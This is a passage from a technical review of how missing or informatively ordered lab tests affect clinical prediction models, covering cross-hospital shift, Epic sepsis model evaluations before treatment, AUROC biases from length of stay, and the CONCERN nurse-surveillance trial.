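*Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models* (Sun, Engelhard and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of handling missing tests in 105,198 admissions to general wards at Duke University Hospital. Every 12 hours, the models predicted whether the patient would die on the ward or move to intensive care in the next 12 hours. The inputs were age, sex, race and 12 laboratory tests. Staff did five of the tests, including potassium, fairly regularly, and the other seven mainly when they were worried about the patient.

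Use of the second group of tests differed far more between patients who deteriorated and those who did not. Staff measured the acidity of arterial blood in 52.9% of the patients who deteriorated and 11.8% of the others, and lactate in 40.0% and 14.5%. Patients who deteriorated had potassium tests only 1.27 times as often as the others, after allowing for length of stay.

Some of this may reflect surgery more than clinicians' worry about a patient. About half the patients with the outcome had been admitted for planned care, compared with 29% of the others, and arterial samples are common during major operations. A planned move to intensive care after surgery would count as deterioration in this study unless the researchers excluded it.

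Filling gaps by predicting each missing result from the patient's other data gave the worst AUROCs with all three types of model. That method assumes that the recorded data explain why a test is missing. Recurrent networks did best, particularly when each test was classed as low, normal, high or unknown. Missingness embedding worked about as well. It represents a missing test by a short list of numbers that the network adjusts during training, so nobody has to choose a filler value or define a normal range.

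Carrying the last result forward helped the simpler models but significantly harmed the performance of the recurrent network that used the four categories. Sun and colleagues think this method imposed a rigid and incorrect structure on the data. It would also have replaced many of the "unknown" entries, removing the information that nobody had repeated the test.

The whole study took place at one hospital, Duke. Because the test patients are also from Duke, whatever a model learns about the meaning of a missing lactate measurement there counts fully toward its measured performance.

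### From one Boston hospital to 204 others

Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, tested whether such gains survive a move. The models predicted death in hospital for patients who were still in intensive care 48 hours after arriving. They used nested sets of inputs, each of which contained everything in the one before:

- A minimal baseline had 10 inputs, including the latest values of six measurements.
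- A snapshot (42 inputs) added other single values, such as urine output.
- Trajectories (326 inputs) added summaries of how severe, how variable and in which direction the measurements were.
- Observation patterns (510 inputs) added how often and when staff took the measurements.
- A final set of 915 inputs added further summaries of both kinds, with little extra benefit.

The training data came from 7,762 MIMIC-III patients whose records were in MetaVision, the software the Boston hospital adopted in 2008. Pike tested the models on 21,682 patients at the same hospital from 2013 onwards, and on 43,878 eICU patients from 204 hospitals.

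| Inputs | Later Boston patients: AUROC | Log loss | eICU patients: AUROC | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | 0.849 | 0.298 | 0.790 | 0.309 |
| Trajectories added | 0.870 | 0.284 | 0.819 | 0.294 |
| Observation patterns added | 0.876 | 0.279 | 0.818 | 0.295 |

Trajectories helped by a similar amount in both places. Observation patterns reduced log loss by 0.0056 in Boston but increased it by 0.0011 in eICU, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 0.0009 to an increase of 0.0036. The eICU result is compatible with no effect, and even the upper end of the interval is a small increase.

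The results varied considerably between hospitals. Among the 79 eICU hospitals with enough patients and deaths to compare reasonably, trajectories improved log loss in 91% and observation patterns improved it in 57%. When Pike weighted every hospital equally, regardless of size, adding the patterns made predictions worse by 0.0034, and this time the interval excluded zero. The result also depended on which Boston patients the model was trained on. In 30 repeats with resampled training data, patterns helped in eICU 11 times, while trajectories helped every time.

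Trajectory summaries such as a maximum partly depend on how many readings were taken, so the comparison shows only what explicit counts and times add to a model that already has some of this information.

Two other 2026 studies, both of which Pike cites, report broadly similar results. In a medRxiv preprint using MIMIC-IV and eICU, Yamamoto and colleagues found that observation features were associated with a larger shift between the databases in models predicting death from sepsis. This result is not fully independent of Pike's, since both studies compare the same Boston hospital with the same collection of American hospitals. In the *International Journal of Medical Informatics*, Zou and colleagues reported that observation features add little beyond trajectories for predicting acute kidney injury in intensive care.

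### The same count at different times

A hospital could take the same number of measurements at different times. To test how much this matters, Pike repeatedly deleted about three-quarters of each eICU patient's measurements, keeping the same number each time but varying which ones. After each deletion, Pike recalculated the inputs and ran the Boston models again without retraining them.

An experiment might keep only 12 of a patient's 48 hourly heart rates. Keeping the most recent 12 leaves the last 12 hours of the record unchanged. Keeping 12 evenly spaced ones leaves one every four hours. Keeping 12 at random will often leave a gap of ten hours or more, which in the training hospital might have meant that staff had stopped worrying about the patient.

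Evenly spread measurements gave better predictions than random ones with every set of inputs. The difference in log loss was 0.007 for the trajectory model and 0.043 for the model with observation patterns. Keeping the most recent measurements also helped the pattern model but not the trajectory model. Pike also compared deleting the final 12 hours of measurements with deleting the same number at random. The loss was 0.007 for the trajectory model and 0.032 for the pattern model.

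The choice of measurements also changes the physiological information in the record, so timing alone doesn't explain these differences. But both models had the same remaining measurements, and the pattern model was far more sensitive. Under random deletion, it lost 0.036 more than the other model, over six times the 0.0056 it had gained in Boston. Few hospitals would delete three-quarters of a chart at random, so this is closer to a stress test than a forecast. Still, it suggests that a model can gain a little accuracy from the pattern and lose much more when charting changes.

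### What retraining restored

Pike also trained models within eICU and tested them on hospitals that had contributed no training patients. Adding observation patterns now reduced log loss by 0.0040, so the pattern is informative in eICU too, and the Boston models had failed to use it. This improvement can't have come from recognising individual hospitals, which was one possible reason for the large effect of care-intensity inputs in the pre-registered sepsis study's eICU analysis.

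The next table shows how adding observation patterns changed log loss in these local models as more measurements went missing. Negative numbers mean the patterns helped.

| Measurements available | Original model | Recalibrated | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.0040 | | |
| Random 50% | −0.0007 | −0.0023 | −0.0038 |
| Random 25% | +0.0050 | −0.0002 | −0.0041 |
| Final 12 hours removed | +0.0180 | +0.0078 | |

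Recalibration stretches and shifts all the predicted probabilities without changing the order of the patients. It recovered much of the benefit when half the measurements remained, so part of the loss came from predictions that were too high or too low overall. Retraining on equally sparse records recovered nearly all of the benefit. But the retrained models did worse on complete records, by 0.0035 after training on half the measurements and by 0.0175 after training on a quarter. Retraining once therefore wouldn't be enough for a hospital whose charting varies from week to week.

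These results probably overstate how well retraining would work after a real change in practice. Random deletion preserves the relative differences between patients. If one patient has 96 readings and another has 12, keeping a quarter leaves them with about 24 and 3, and a retrained model can learn the new scale. If a protocol gave every patient the same number of readings, the difference would disappear and retraining could not recover it.

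Pike also used 10,909 other eICU patients to combine the Boston trajectory and pattern models. The coefficient on the pattern model was 0.50 with complete records, 0.26 with half the measurements and 0.09 with a quarter. The combined model did better than the recalibrated pattern model alone in all three cases. A hospital that can't retrain a model from scratch could use this approach to reduce its reliance on the pattern, if it has enough patients with known outcomes.

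### Recency as a training aid

Developers may also benefit from a pattern that they don't intend to use. A 2021 study used logistic regressions to predict when patients would start vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure. The models had 62 physiological inputs and 35 flags for whether staff had taken a measurement recently or at all. The data covered 12,999 intensive-care admissions from the Boston hospital, plus 2,137 intensive-care admissions and 59,750 general-ward admissions from a hospital system in Memphis.

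Lactate tests were much more common in intensive care in Boston than in Memphis. In Boston, 85% of patients who received vasopressors had one in their first 24 hours, compared with 63% of the others. In Memphis, the figures were 20% and 10%.

Models that used both physiology and the flags did best on the data they were trained on, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.89 four hours ahead. This is weak evidence for the flags, because extra inputs nearly always appear to help when a model is scored on its training patients. Tests on other patient groups are more informative. Boston models with only the flags often did no better than chance in Memphis. The researchers also compared models that used both inputs with physiology-only models at 12 prediction times in each of two target groups. The models with flags did better in 21 of 24 comparisons when transferred between the Memphis ward and intensive care,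 but in only 2 of 24 when transferred from Boston to Memphis.

The researchers then took the Boston models trained on both values and flags, and ignored the flags when making predictions in Memphis. These models consistently did better than the same models with the flags, and often better than models trained without them.

An invented hospital can show why. Half its patients have no lactate test, and the model gets a normal value of 1 for them.

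| Patients | Share of patients | Lactate in the model | Risk of needing vasopressors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 50% | 1 (filler) | 5% |
| Test, normal result | 25% | 1 | 15% |
| Test, high result | 25% | 3 | 25% |

A model without flags can't separate the first two groups. Their average risk is 8.3%, so the model learns that a high lactate adds 16.7 percentage points. But among patients who had the test, a high result adds only 10 points. The other 6.7 points arise because doctors had reasons to test some patients and not others. With a flag, the model can attribute 10 points to having the test and 10 to the high result.

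Suppose a second hospital tests everyone on arrival, and a high lactate still adds 10 points of risk. The model trained without a flag gives lactate too much weight. It would rank a patient with high lactate above one whose low blood pressure adds 13 points, although the second patient is at greater risk. The model trained with a flag has the right weight for lactate if the flag is then ignored. Its predictions may still be too high or too low overall, so the second hospital would need to recalibrate it.

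The real models showed signs of this. Without flags, the Boston model had learned an odd relationship between average blood pressure and risk. When trained with the flags, it associated lower pressure with higher risk, as a doctor would expect. Six physiological coefficients had significantly opposite signs in different groups of patients when the models had no flags, compared with only two when they did.

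The method has limits. The researchers thought of it after seeing their first results, and it clearly worked only for the models trained in Boston. For those trained in Memphis, keeping the flags was usually better. The method suits regression, where each input makes a separate contribution that a developer can remove, but in a model built from decision trees, the flag may determine how the model uses lactate. The method also assumes that a high lactate means much the same among tested patients in both hospitals, which may be untrue if one hospital tests only the very sick.

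### When the software changes

A measurement shift can happen without any change in how staff care for patients. *Rethinking clinical prediction* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2018) studied what happened when the Boston hospital replaced its record system in 2008, using 21,877 intensive-care stays from 2001 to 2012. The public version of MIMIC-III hides the year of each admission, but the researchers had permission to use the years.

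For each measurement and hour, the models' inputs were the latest value, a flag for whether staff had taken the measurement that hour, and the number of hours since they last took it. GRU-D uses the same three kinds of input, but the models here were random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. When tested on data from ten years later, a model trained on data from 2001 and 2002 lost about 0.3 in AUROC for predicting death and about 0.15 for predicting a stay longer than three days.

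Much of the loss came from a change in the codes for each measurement. The old system stored white blood cell counts under three codes, and the new one used a fourth. A model that used only the old codes would receive no white cell counts after 2008, and its flags would mark the test as missing even when the laboratory had done it. When Nestor and colleagues merged the codes for the same measurement, a model trained on data from 2001 and 2002 reached an AUROC of 0.744 in 2012. Merging the codes and retraining each year on all earlier data kept performance close to that of a model trained on a random mixture of years.

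The values disappeared along with the flags, so the failure doesn't show that the flags caused it. Pike tested the same software change after matching the variables. Observation patterns still improved predictions when models were trained on the old system and tested on the new one. Both findings suggest that a change in software is much easier to correct than a change in why staff take measurements, because a person can look up what the new codes mean.

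Nestor and colleagues also found that a coma score alone predicted death with an AUROC above 0.77 while the hospital used its old code. Pike had to leave this score out because the databases recorded it differently. A model with such a strong physiological input might have gained less from observation patterns, even in Boston.

### When theory says a shift is harmless

Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) formalize the problem in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, having encountered it in vaccination records. Only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 at one healthcare provider were recorded as vaccinated, although the true figure for the region was between 75.7% and 90.3%. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would jump without any change in people's health.

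In their notation, the model's inputs are X̃ = X ⊙ ξ, where X is the patient's true values and ξ has a 1 for each recorded value and a 0 for each missing one. Multiplying them item by item turns the missing values into zeros. A missingness shift means two hospitals have the same mix of patients and the same relationship between X and the outcome Y, but different rules for which values get recorded.

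Suppose the model also receives the flags, ξ. Zhou and colleagues prove that P(Y | X̃, ξ) is the same in both hospitals if values go missing at random or for reasons that depend only on variables recorded for everyone. The best prediction for a given chart therefore doesn't change, even if such charts become more or less common. The model may still need adjusting if the new hospital produces kinds of chart that were absent from training.

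Without flags for missing values, a change in how often values are missing can make a model's predictions much worse, even if the values go missing purely at random. In one example, two inputs always have the same true value. The first is nearly always missing in the training hospital, so the model learns to rely on the second. In the new hospital the second is nearly always missing, and the model does no better than predicting the average for everyone. In another of their examples, the model does far worse than predicting the average.

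This is a good argument for flags when the theorem's assumptions hold. In that case, a flag carries no information about the outcome beyond what the other inputs contain, and only lets the model distinguish real zeros from those that stand in for missing values. The assumptions fail when a flag improves predictions because a doctor noticed something that nobody recorded, which is the use that matters most here. In the three hospitals of the earlier worked example, the risk for a frequently charted patient was 15.3%, 8.0% and 4.3%, so no single prediction could have been right for all three.

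Rockenschaub, Xian and colleagues (2024) reach a compatible result in *Robust prediction under missingness shifts*. The best predictor that uses the pattern remains valid if recorded data fully explain the missing values in both hospitals, but practical methods that try to approximate it are not always reliable even then. Catoire and colleagues warn that developers can also cause a shift in the pattern, especially when they avoid gaps by including measurements that won't be available once the model is in use.

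Models can also be trained to handle shifts that nobody can specify in advance. *MIRRAMS* (2025) describes a training method that simulates different patterns of missing values and penalises the model for depending on anything irrelevant to the outcome. The method requires no assumption about why values are missing, but it can perform worse if the simulated patterns differ too much from the real ones.

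### Is varied training data a remedy?

The Boston models didn't benefit from observation patterns in eICU, but models trained on eICU did benefit from them in Boston.

| Training patients | Test patients | Change in log loss from adding patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, 7,762 | Boston, 2013 onwards | −0.0056 |
| Boston, 7,762 | eICU | +0.0011 |
| eICU, all | Boston, MetaVision period | −0.0054 |
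| eICU, all | Boston, 2013 onwards | −0.0038 |
| eICU, 7,762 | Boston, MetaVision period | −0.0084 |
| eICU, 7,762 | Boston, 2013 onwards | −0.0020 |

Pike suggests that training on many hospitals helps a model learn which patterns are informative everywhere. The number of patients can't fully explain the gain, which remained when the eICU training set was cut to the size of the Boston one. Adding the later Boston patients to the Boston training set made it larger but hardly more varied, and produced no clear benefit in eICU.

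The worked example shows how pooling data from different hospitals could help. Frequent charting signals danger in its first hospital and safety in the one that moves dying patients to comfort care. In the pooled data, the death rate is 8.0% both for patients whom nurses chart frequently and for the rest, so a simple model would learn to ignore the flag. The model would be safer but would gain nothing from the pattern. A gain in a new hospital requires patterns that mean much the same in most places, and Pike's results from unseen eICU hospitals suggest that some exist.

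Pike could not separate the effect of the variety of hospitals from the effects of other differences between eICU and MIMIC, including their patients, treatments and definitions of variables. Models can also transfer better in one direction than the other when each training set comes from a single hospital and neither is therefore more varied. *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock* reports that models trained on data from Amsterdam worked better in Boston than Boston models did in Amsterdam. It attributes this to the Amsterdam database giving ages and weights only in broad groups to protect privacy.

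A cleaner test would use only eICU. Researchers could train one model on patients from a single large hospital and another on the same number of patients from dozens of hospitals, then compare how much observation patterns improve each model's predictions at hospitals that neither was trained on. Until someone does this, varied training data is a promising remedy supported by one suggestive result. A study of 216,536 intensive-care stays in Switzerland, Boston and eICU offers some indirect support, because adjusting an existing sepsis model to a new hospital worked less well than training on the merged data. But that comparison concerned whole models, so it doesn't show how merging the data affected the contribution of the measurement pattern.

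Even a model trained on data from many hospitals needs local testing, and an average score may hide its failures for some patients. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends training under one measurement policy, testing under another, and reporting results separately for patients with different patterns of missing data. In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, You, Ou and Shi tested prediction sets designed to contain the true outcome for 90% of patients. The sets met that target overall in an intensive-care dataset called GOSSIS, but they contained the true outcome for only 82% of patients in a group with few missing values. This group resembles the heavily tested patients for whom the Boston test-ordering model's sets failed most often.

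## Evidence from deployed early-warning systems

A model that relies on staff behaviour can score well at its own hospital and be useless as an alarm, because it may go off only after staff have recognised the problem. Researchers can check for this by discarding every prediction made after staff first acted. The best-known check of this kind was done on the Epic sepsis model, an alarm built into the record software that Epic Systems sells to American hospitals.

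### The Epic sepsis model before and after treatment begins

The original version of the model is a logistic regression that scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and its inputs include antibiotics. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested it on 77,582 adult stays at the University of Michigan's hospital from October 2018 to December 2020. They excluded patients who already had sepsis on admission. Patients developed sepsis in 3,766 of these stays (4.9%), by a definition combining SEP-1 with the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

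The researchers represented each stay by its highest score, because an alert goes off the first time a score reaches the hospital's threshold, which was six at Michigan. They did this with three cut-off times. The earliest was the first sign of treatment, meaning an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
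|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the earliest cut-off, sepsis was about as common among flagged patients as among all patients. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes this accuracy as "no better than a coin toss". In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, staff had placed at least one of the four orders before the patient met the criteria. The 0.62 therefore includes many predictions made after clinicians had recognized the sepsis. Most evaluations report this kind of figure because excluding predictions made after the onset of sepsis seems strict enough.

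Kamran and colleagues also tried separate cut-offs for different orders.

| Scores included, all before the sepsis criteria | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Before fluids | 0.61 |
| Before antibiotics and fluids | 0.55 |
| Before blood cultures | 0.53 |
| Before blood cultures and lactate tests | 0.49 |

The AUROC fell further when the researchers cut off patients' records at test orders than when they cut them off at treatment orders. They suggest that the model benefits from clinicians' intuition, since a doctor who orders a blood culture often strongly suspects sepsis. But they point out that test orders tended to come earlier, which makes prediction harder for any model. A lactate test was the first of the four orders in 47.1% of the sepsis cases, antibiotics in 23.7% and a blood culture in 20.0%. Cutting off the records at fluid orders made little difference, partly because staff ordered fluids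 in only 29% of cases, so most records were unchanged.

### What the highest score rewards

When each patient is represented by their highest score, patients who stay longer tend to have higher values, whether or not they have sepsis, because they are scored more times.

Suppose a model is useless and its scores are independent random numbers, all from the same distribution. A patient with sepsis has n₁ scores and a patient without it has n₀. If someone pools all n₁ + n₀ scores, each is equally likely to be the highest. The chance that the highest belongs to the patient with sepsis, which is the AUROC, is therefore

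AUROC = n₁ / (n₁ + n₀)

At Michigan, the median stay was 268 hours for patients with sepsis and 86 hours for the others. At three scores an hour, those stays produce 804 and 258 scores, so random numbers would get an AUROC of 804 / (804 + 258), or 0.76. This figure is rough because stays vary widely, and some patients without sepsis stay longer than some with it. If the lengths of stay follow a lognormal distribution with the medians and spreads that Kamran and colleagues report, averaging over all pairs of patients gives about 0.71. Compared with either figure, an AUROC of 0.87 for scores until discharge is much less impressive than it looks, and it is less impressive still because many of those scores came after the diagnosis.

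Real scores are correlated, which can weaken the effect, depending on the kind of correlation. If a random score changes only once an hour, the patients have 268 and 86 independent scores, and the ratio stays the same. The effect shrinks when some patients have persistently higher scores than others, for example because they are older. Suppose half the variance in a useless model's scores comes from such lasting differences, unrelated to sepsis, and half from independent noise. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC falls from 0.76 to about 0.59. If each patient's score never changed, the length of stay would make no difference and the AUROC would be 0.50.

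### Whether shorter records explain the fall to 0.47

The same effect can lower a model's AUROC when researchers cut short the records of patients with sepsis. Half of Michigan's sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, when they would have had about 15 scores, and the first sign of treatment usually came even earlier. If patients without sepsis kept all 258 scores, independent random scores would give an AUROC of 0.05. If the scores also reflected lasting differences between patients, the AUROC would be about 0.24. A model with an AUROC of 0.47 in these conditions could therefore provide a good deal of real information.

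How far this applies depends on where Kamran and colleagues cut the records of patients without sepsis, which they don't specify in their main text. They may have used those patients' whole stays, or stopped at the first lactate test or antibiotic order for patients who had one. Neither choice would guarantee records of similar length in the two groups. The result of 0.47 (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.48) is slightly but clearly worse than chance. A model with no information should get 0.50 if the groups have equal opportunities for a high score, so records of unequal length are one plausible reason for the shortfall.

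The earlier cut-off left the model with less data. Sepsis patients' charts had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 when the patients met the criteria. To account for this, Kamran and colleagues divided the sepsis patients into five groups by the number of orders available at the first sign of treatment. In every group, the model did worse before treatment than before the criteria were met, although the gap narrowed as the number of orders rose.

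This makes it unlikely that the model failed only because some charts were nearly empty. But the records were still unequal. Within each group, the earlier cut-off gave the same patients fewer scores than the later one, and the researchers compared every group with all the patients who never developed sepsis. If shorter records were the cause, the gap should also narrow among patients who had already been in hospital for days, because losing the last few hours matters less for them.

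In their other, more informative check, they built a simple baseline model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders, and applied the same cut-offs.

| Model | Before the sepsis criteria | Before the first sign of treatment | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis model | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Baseline without orders | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.09 |

The baseline model, which used no orders, still lost 0.09, so more than half of the Epic model's drop may have come from shorter records and the difficulty of predicting sepsis earlier. The remaining 0.06 is a better estimate than the full drop of how much the Epic model depended on treatment and test orders. This estimate is still uncertain because shorter records reduce performance more when a model's scores fluctuate more. The baseline's scores would be steadier, since past visits and demographics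 hardly change during a stay.

In the study, the Epic model's score reached the alert threshold before the first sign of treatment in only 20% of sepsis cases. This figure doesn't depend on the patients without sepsis, so it holds whatever the correct AUROC is. A lower threshold would catch more cases before treatment but would also cause more false alarms.

### Evaluations that change the result without changing the model

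*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) documents the highest-score effect in real data. The researchers trained neural networks on intensive-care stays in MIMIC-IV and applied them, without retraining, to 40,132 stays at the Charité hospital in Berlin, 10.3% of which involved sepsis. They scored the same predictions in several ways, with and without "onset matching". Onset matching pairs each patient who did not develop sepsis with one who did, and cuts off both records at the same number of hours after admission.

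Matching raised the highest-score AUROC by 0.04 in Boston and by 0.08 in Berlin. Before matching, patients without sepsis had longer records and so more chances of a high score, which made the models look worse than they were. Michigan's figure for scores until discharge had the opposite bias because the patients with sepsis had the longer records.

Matching had the opposite effect on a method that takes one prediction per patient, six hours before the onset of sepsis. Without matching, the prediction for patients who don't develop sepsis is taken six hours before the end of their record, when many are well enough to leave. They are easy to distinguish from patients who are about to become septic. Matching removed this advantage and lowered the AUROC in Boston by 0.14.

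The researchers prefer a third method, which scores every hourly prediction by whether sepsis began within the next six hours. On this measure, the models reached 0.84 in Boston and 0.67 in Berlin. An alarm set to catch 80% of the hours just before sepsis would have gone off 0.25 times an hour for patients without sepsis in Boston and 0.55 times an hour for those in Berlin. The models' inputs included missing-value flags, which the researchers list among the possible reasons for the drop, along with differences in testing and in the definition of sepsis. They didn't test the models without the flags, so the study doesn't show how much of the drop came from the measurement pattern.

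Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a similar gap in a newer version of the Epic model. They used 31,951 emergency visits and hospital stays at three hospitals near Boston, 1,049 of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.86 when they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset for sepsis cases and the highest score at any time for the others. The average AUROC was 0.62 when they tested, hour by hour, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. At the threshold they used, switching from the first method to the second raised the number of false alerts per true alert from 6 to 24.

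The formula can explain only part of this gap. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 4.7 hours, so if every sepsis patient had a full eight-hour window, random scores would give 8 / 12.7, or 0.63. Many had a shorter one, because 72% of the sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission. Comparing patients hour by hour is also harder, because after a day the people with minor problems have gone home and the model has to rank those who were ill enough to stay. The 0.62 is therefore a better guide to how the model would perform for a doctor on the ward. The 0.86 partly reflects how well it separates people who need a bed from people who don't.

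### The newer version and clinical recognition

Epic released the second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, while more than 100 still used the original. The researchers tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan.

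The second version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria. When Wong and colleagues excluded scores that came after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a body-fluid culture, the range fell slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90. In the cases the model caught, its score passed the threshold a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order, depending on the site. The original version did worse at every site and, unlike the new one, did not maintain moderate performance before clinicians recognized sepsis. This supports Kamran and colleagues' main finding about the original version.

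At Michigan, the second version lost only 0.02 when the researchers moved the cut-off to clinical recognition, while the original had lost 0.15 in the earlier study. The two figures aren't directly comparable because Wong and colleagues included people who visited the emergency department and went home, used a different definition of sepsis, and tested a model tuned to each site. They also excluded sepsis patients who met the criteria within the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises that scores are unreliable before that result is available. This removed 30.1% of Michigan's sepsis cases. For those patients, the alarm can't come before staff order a blood count, because it depends on the result.

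Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, repeated Kamran and colleagues' test at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in New England. They trained the second version of the sepsis model on about 250,000 local encounters, then ran it on another 198,494 without showing staff the scores. Its AUROC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 for SEP-1 and 0.85 for the CDC's surveillance definition. They report no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognized sepsis under any of the three definitions.

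For Sepsis-3, that conclusion follows largely from the definition. Dutta and colleagues dated the start of Sepsis-3 from the first qualifying culture or antibiotic order, so their main analysis had already discarded most of the scores that came after those orders. Cutting the records at cultures and antibiotics could therefore hardly change the result. The AUROC fell a little under SEP-1, which doesn't use these orders to date sepsis.

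The first lactate order is a more useful cut-off for Sepsis-3, because it isn't used to determine when sepsis began. When the model was scored only on data from before that order, its AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, but its AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38. This analysis probably left out patients who never had a lactate test, which would explain the higher AUPRC by making sepsis more common among those who remained. If so, the model was ranking patients whose doctors would soon be worried enough to order the test. An AUROC of 0.75 is fairly encouraging in that group, because the doctors' suspicion can't account for most of the model's ability to separate patients with sepsis from those without it.

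The overall AUROC of 0.89 also depends heavily on which patients the study included. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and only 0.3% of these involved sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was again 0.75. At a threshold chosen to balance missed cases against false alarms, the system would have flagged 21% of all encounters and caught 82% of the sepsis cases, a median of 3.4 hours early. It would have raised about eight false alarms for every true one.

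These results are good evidence that the second version gives more early warning than the first, but they don't show that it has stopped using the measurement pattern. Its inputs include nursing assessments, procedures and drugs given, and Dutta and colleagues left most missing values as they were, which lets decision trees use the absence of a test as information. The evaluation discards only what happened after a few chosen orders, but a nurse's extra check or an order for a chest scan can come hours before the first antibiotic and still reflect someone's suspicion.

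### CONCERN, an alarm that uses nurses' worries on purpose

The CONCERN warning system is designed to detect nurses' concern, according to University of Colorado Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients*. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, the system uses signals such as the frequency and timing of nurses' assessments to calculate a risk score every hour and shows the score to the whole care team.

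The researchers tested CONCERN in a cluster-randomised trial, assigning whole hospital units, rather than individual patients, to CONCERN or usual care. The trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, covered about 60,000 admissions to 74 units in two American health systems. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, reports that 0.55% of patients in the CONCERN units died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, a difference of one death for every 250 patients.

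| Outcome in units with CONCERN, compared with usual care | Change |
|---|---|
| Risk of death in hospital | 35.6% lower |
| Length of stay | 11.2% shorter |
| Risk of sepsis | 7.5% lower |
| Risk of an unanticipated transfer to intensive care | 24.9% higher |

These figures come from Columbia University. The reduction calculated from the raw death rates is 42%, so the 35.6% figure is probably adjusted for differences between the units or their patients.

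The increase in transfers could be part of how the system works, since doctors who learn sooner that a patient is getting worse may move that patient to intensive care while treatment can still help. It also adds to the demand for intensive care. Liu, a clinician who reviewed the trial for the website JournalFeed, was enthusiastic about the results but thought hospitals should increase their intensive-care capacity before adopting such a system.

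A randomised trial is much stronger evidence of benefit than any AUROC, because it measures what happened to patients. But this trial randomised 74 units rather than 60,000 individual patients, so chance differences between units matter more. Staff could see the scores and so knew which units had the system, and the extra attention may itself have helped. Deaths in hospital don't include deaths soon after discharge, and shorter stays leave less time for a death to occur in hospital. The trial also covered only two health systems, a small sample of the ways nurses chart, which matters more for CONCERN than for an alarm that uses only vital signs.

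The trial compared CONCERN only with usual care, so it can't show that a complicated model was necessary. A count of extra vital-sign checks, or a button for nurses to press, might have produced some of the same benefit. The trial also can't show that CONCERN detects anything about patients' physical condition that nurses had missed, and its developers don't claim that it does.

### How old information can still help

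CONCERN can be useful even if nurses learn nothing new from it, because other staff also make decisions about a patient. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, which explains the system's rationale, notes that other staff rarely look at the concerns nurses document. On a paper chart, a nurse could circle a worrying value in red or put a coloured sheet at the front. Electronic records lack an equally visible signal, and CONCERN is designed to provide one.

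Suppose a nurse becomes uneasy about a patient at 2 a.m. and starts checking him every half hour. His blood pressure is still normal, and she doesn't want to wake a doctor without a clear reason. The doctor sees the chart on her morning round at 8 a.m. and orders blood cultures. If a score based on the extra checks reaches the doctor at 3 a.m., the doctor can act five hours earlier, although the nurse has been uneasy since 2 a.m.

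In Kamran and colleagues' test, clinical recognition would begin with the doctor's order at 8 a.m., so the 3 a.m. score would count as early warning. If the cut-off were the nurse's first extra check, there would be no information left for the score to use. The result of the evaluation therefore depends on whose recognition the researchers choose as the cut-off. For an alarm that informs doctors, the doctor's first action is a reasonable cut-off, as long as the researchers report that the nurse had already recognized the problem.

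An alarm based on antibiotic orders is less useful, because the doctor who receives the alert has usually already placed the order. Kamran and colleagues cite research by Burgin and colleagues, who found that using the original Epic model didn't shorten the time to antibiotics for patients with sepsis. However, Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study in which the odds of death from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after an alert based on the model was introduced. That study used billing codes to identify sepsis, and they warn that greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to record milder cases, which would lower the death rate without preventing any deaths.

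### Patients whom nobody suspects

An alarm that only passes on staff concern can't help a patient nobody is worried about. Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, argue that alarms based on diagnostic tests may be least reliable for these patients, who need them most. If a doctor overlooks sepsis and doesn't order a lactate test, a model may treat the missing result as a sign of low risk. The low score then reassures the doctor, who waits even longer to order the test. Prasad and colleagues call this an "awareness deadlock" and point out that such an alarm would be worse than none.

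Some developers have unintentionally built models that use whether a test was done as a predictor. Prasad and colleagues describe a published sepsis model with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.97, whose developers replaced every missing value with −9,999 because it improved performance. A patient without a lactate test therefore had an impossibly low lactate value, which the model could distinguish from any real result. Prasad and colleagues also cite a review of 107 prediction models, none of which had accounted for informative observation.

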